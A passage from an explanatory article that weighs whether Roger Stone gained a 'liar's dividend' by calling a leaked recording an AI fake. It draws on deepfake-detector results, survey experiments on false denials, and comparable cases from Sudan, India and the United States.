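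Specialists now often combine many models. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Tuquero in 2024 that he could not recommend any audio deepfake detector, after his group had tested 14 of them. Poynter (2026) reports that by March 2026 he and a colleague were running 83 algorithms on a suspect clip about Bill and Hillary Clinton. Sixty-seven rated it more likely fake than real, and 16 did not. The researchers also looked for other signs of fabrication. The split in the results shows why a single score, even from current software, is a poor basis for a public accusation of forgery.

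A current detector would probably produce a more informative result for the Stone clip than AI Voice Detector did in January 2024. But it would still be analyzing a 19-second excerpt that Mediaite edited before posting, and DW Innovation warns that editing and sharing weaken the traces of AI. A finding of "no AI" also would not rule out a misleading splice, because an editor can make one by cutting and rearranging genuine speech.

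## Whether the episode shows a liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes* (2018), by the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Most of the harms they describe come from fakes that convince people of things that never happened, but the liar's dividend comes from false denials. An accused person could make a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky because somebody may expose it. They could also call a genuine recording a fake, which takes no technical skill.

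In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron argue that the liar's dividend grows with "success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes", because warnings teach people that a convincing recording may be false but usually not how to tell which ones are. They also expected deepfakes to give people an excuse to reject evidence they disliked.

Richard Hasen applied the idea of the liar's dividend to Stone almost immediately, in a post on Election Law Blog. The comparison is natural, but Hasen relied on a story that quoted the audio without publishing it, and he offered no evidence of his own that the recording was genuine.

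Stone received a liar's dividend only if the recording is real and calling it an AI fake helped him. Nobody has established that the recording is real. If it is fake, Stone told the truth, and any benefit he got from saying so was deserved. If he said the words but forgot them, he was mistaken rather than lying, though he could have benefited in the same way.

### What Stone may have gained

Some news outlets hedged their reporting. CNN, for instance, told viewers it had not verified the clip. Stone's claim probably added little to their caution, because journalists would have had good reason to hedge even if he had never mentioned AI. Mediaite relied on an anonymous source and posted only an edited excerpt.

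Stone benefited more clearly from the long interview in The Western Journal. The interview was mainly about his AI claim, and the site repeated his detector score. But many readers of a conservative site were probably already sympathetic to him, and it is unclear whether the interview changed anyone's mind.

Stone may also have gained from lasting doubt. Somebody who denies a clear recording of their own voice has to explain whose voice it is. When Stone disowned the Mo'Kelly audio in 2020, he offered several explanations that were hard to reconcile. By 2024 he could give a single explanation, AI, that most people had heard of. The dispute is still open nearly three years later, but it would have stayed open whatever Stone said, because Mediaite withheld the original file.

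The main evidence that Stone's denial didn't help him is that the Capitol Police reportedly investigated anyway, and Swalwell called for a prosecution. The denial did not end the story, but police have to look into such threats even when the suspect denies making them. An AI claim would be more useful later, when prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove that the voice was Stone's.

No poll comparing opinions of Stone before and after his denial has surfaced, and he was not running for office, so there are no election results to examine either. The best evidence on whether such denials work comes from experiments about other politicians.

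### Five experiments on false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. They were then randomly assigned a response from the politician that the researchers had written, and were told so at the end. Because the scandals were real, the researchers knew that every claim of fakery was false, whereas Stone's claim has not been shown to be false.

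The experiment used two kinds of false claim. In one, the politician said that people can't know what is true with so much misinformation around. In the other, the politician blamed opponents and tried to rally supporters. The comparison group saw no response from the politician. All participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

In Study 1, 2,503 people either read about the scandal or watched a video of it. Study 4 repeated the experiment with 4,432 people. The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.

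| Politician's claim | Text, Study 1 | Text, Study 4 | Video, Study 1 | Video, Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In Study 1, about 44% of the people who read about the scandal opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who claimed misinformation. Studies 2 and 5, with 2,518 and 2,838 participants, used only text. Across all four studies, politicians in text scandals gained an average of 0.17 in support when they appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 when they blamed opponents. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more supportive.

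The gap between text and video may partly reflect the wording of the denials. Politicians responding to a video said it was a deepfake, while those responding to text said the story was false and misleading. The deepfake claim may be harder to believe because it implies that somebody made a fake video.

Study 3 is especially relevant to whether blaming AI helped Stone more than a simple denial would have. It used text scandals and 2,996 participants to compare the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a simple denial. Claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a simple denial, a difference that could easily be chance. If a simple denial works about as well, Stone may have gained little by calling the recording an AI fake. Schiff and colleagues also mention the possibility that widespread misinformation makes simple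 denials more effective.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people believed the politicians. In Study 5, 44% of those who saw no response agreed that the politician "really said" the words, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two false claims. Earlier studies, which asked a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief compared with no response. Some people may support a politician more after a denial without believing it. In Study 2, a fact-check removed the gain in support, although the gain was small.

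For four days the public had only Mediaite's transcript, and in the experiments these false claims worked best against text. People could then hear the clip, but the experiments did not test audio alone, which Schiff and colleagues left for future research. The effect for audio might fall somewhere between those for text and video, because a voice is more direct evidence than a transcript but gives listeners no face or setting to recognise.

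Stone's post of 14 January, in which he linked the clip to his loyalty to Trump, closely resembles the claim that blames opponents. That was the only claim to work against video, and only in Study 4, just after the 2022 midterm elections. The researchers suggest that stronger partisan feeling around the elections may have helped, or that people were more familiar with deepfakes by then. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in Study 1 to 8% in Study 4. Stone was writing the day before the Iowa caucuses, after another year of publicity about AI, so conditions may have favoured him.

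But the politicians in the experiments had made offensive remarks, mostly about identity, and were no longer in office. Stone was accused of saying that a congressman had to die. People might be less forgiving of that, or more willing to believe that somebody invented it.

### A leaked recording in Sudan

In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) examined public reactions to a false claim that an audio recording was made with AI. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said on X that opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording of him talking with two other men. He argued that this was easy because samples of the three men's voices were publicly available. Investigations later showed that the recording was authentic.

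Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post. About 91% expressed distrust and 3% uncertainty. Two comments (1.9%) accepted his explanation. The most common reason commenters gave for distrust was that AI could not have made such a recording in 2023. Commenters pointed to overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others cited Ardol's reputation or told him to stand by his words.

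Ardol gained little from these commenters, and the case is a warning against assuming that a false AI claim will work. But the most-liked comments under a politician's post are not a representative sample of the public, and the recording in that case gave people much more to judge than Stone's 19-second clip did.

The result also doesn't show that the commenters were good at spotting fakes. Mohamed used the same method on a post sharing an actual deepfake of Sudan's army chief, and 82% of the 106 comments expressed distrust. Most of the reasons concerned the person who posted it or the story he attached to it, and only about a tenth concerned AI. Commenters distrusted a fake recording and a false claim of fakery at fairly similar rates, often because of who was speaking.

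A claim of AI fakery had more success in another Sudanese case. Early in the civil war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports that included 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumour. About 53% of them believed the video was real, while the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Many Sudanese wanted Hemedti gone, whereas Ardol's commenters had little wish to excuse him. Stone had committed supporters and opponents, so his denial may have persuaded his supporters but not his opponents.

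### Similar American cases

In December 2023, weeks before Mediaite's story, Donald Trump similarly claimed that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, was using AI in its television advertisements to make him look bad. The advertisement in question showed well-known gaffes, such as Trump calling the California town of Paradise "Pleasure". According to a Washington Post report reprinted by Press Herald, journalists had covered these incidents widely and many people had witnessed them. Anyone could therefore check Trump's claim against other footage, whereas Greco is the only named witness to the restaurant conversation.

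In August 2026 a surveillance camera filmed Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida, going through a voter's mailbox while he was campaigning door to door. Goodwin (2026), in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, reports that Fine's office confirmed to the news site TMZ that the video showed him. He later told a reporter, "It might have been an AI video." This looks like an attempt to gain a liar's dividend, but the remark was also easy to check, because his own office had already confirmed the video. In Stone's case, nobody on his side has confirmed that he said the words.

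The case of Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, is much closer to Stone's. In November 2025 an anonymous Reddit user posted a 25-second clip of a man, identified as Moss, saying that the whole purpose of his congressional campaign was to secure continued American support for Israel. The clip attracted little attention until a primary opponent shared it in July 2026. Moss called it "manipulated and unsourced" and later said it was either edited together or completely fabricated.

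Experts examined the Moss clip for The Washington Post. Hany Farid found no sign of AI generation and thought it did not sound spliced. The file's metadata suggested it came from an iPhone. Henk van Ess, an investigator who specialises in AI-generated content, reported that a commercial detector had not flagged the clip and that ElevenLabs said its software had not produced it. Neither man could authenticate the clip, and neither ran a biometric comparison to check whether the voice was Moss's. Moss's spokesperson did not answer when the Post asked whether Moss denied making specific statements in the clip.

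Like Stone's recording, the Moss clip is short, comes from an unknown source and lacks context that might change its meaning. The evidence that it is genuine is somewhat stronger because independent experts examined it and published their findings, though they could not settle the question.

The Moss clip also had political consequences before anyone had established whether it was real. On 20 August the streamer Hasan Piker showed his viewers a post quoting it, and Piker's comments about American Jews drew criticism from both parties. Michigan's Democratic Senate nominee had campaigned with Piker and had to distance himself. So Moss's denial, true or not, did not stop the clip from spreading.

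In a similar case from India, somebody leaked a 26-second recording in April 2023 in which a politician from Tamil Nadu appeared to accuse his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. He called the recording "machine generated". Press Herald reports that experts were unsure whether it was real.

The October 2026 dispute over James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, is less like Stone's than it first appears. Talarico had been out of public view for nine days, and his office said he had the flu. On 11 October the conservative influencer Nick Sortor posted a 47-second recording of a phone call and said it proved that Talarico had been a patient at an Ohio mental health centre. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) includes a transcript in which a woman who says she works at the centre tells the caller that Talarico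 "was just discharged this evening".

The centre publicly stated that it had never treated Talarico, and he wrote that he had never been to Ohio. *The Viral Talarico Rumor That Fell Apart in Hours* (Saul, 2026) covered the claim as a rumour that quickly collapsed. Talarico's voice is not in the recording, and his quoted denials dispute what the woman said, not whether AI made the call. The call could be a genuine recording of someone who was mistaken. Unlike Stone, Talarico had an institution that could contradict the claim directly.

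### When the person denying it is right

A fake recording of JD Vance criticising Elon Musk spread on social media in March 2025 as a leak. One copy on TikTok received 1.5 million views. Vance's spokesperson called it "100% fake". FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Share Phony ‘Leaked’ Audio of Vance Criticizing Musk* (2025) quotes an analysis by GetReal Labs, a company that examines manufactured media. GetReal Labs took the best available copy, isolated the voice and removed the background noise. It concluded that the recording was "likely inauthentic" because the rhythm and intonation did not match Vance's usual speech and the voice did not sound like his.

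Vance's position would have looked much like Stone's to an ordinary listener. Each man faced a damaging, low-quality recording from an unnamed source, and each man's side flatly called it fake. Mediaite at least vouched for its source, while the posts about Vance gave none.

While Stone was disputing Mediaite's clip in January 2024, the Pikesville principal was struggling to convince people that a recording was fake, a denial that proved true. Press Herald reports that people commenting on social media overwhelmingly seemed to believe the recording, although the principal's union said it was AI-generated. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), by the researchers who ran the American experiments, warns that politicians may struggle to rebut a real deepfake if people find audio and video so convincing. If the restaurant recording is fake, Stone faces the same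 difficulty, and his earlier denials make it harder for him to persuade anyone.
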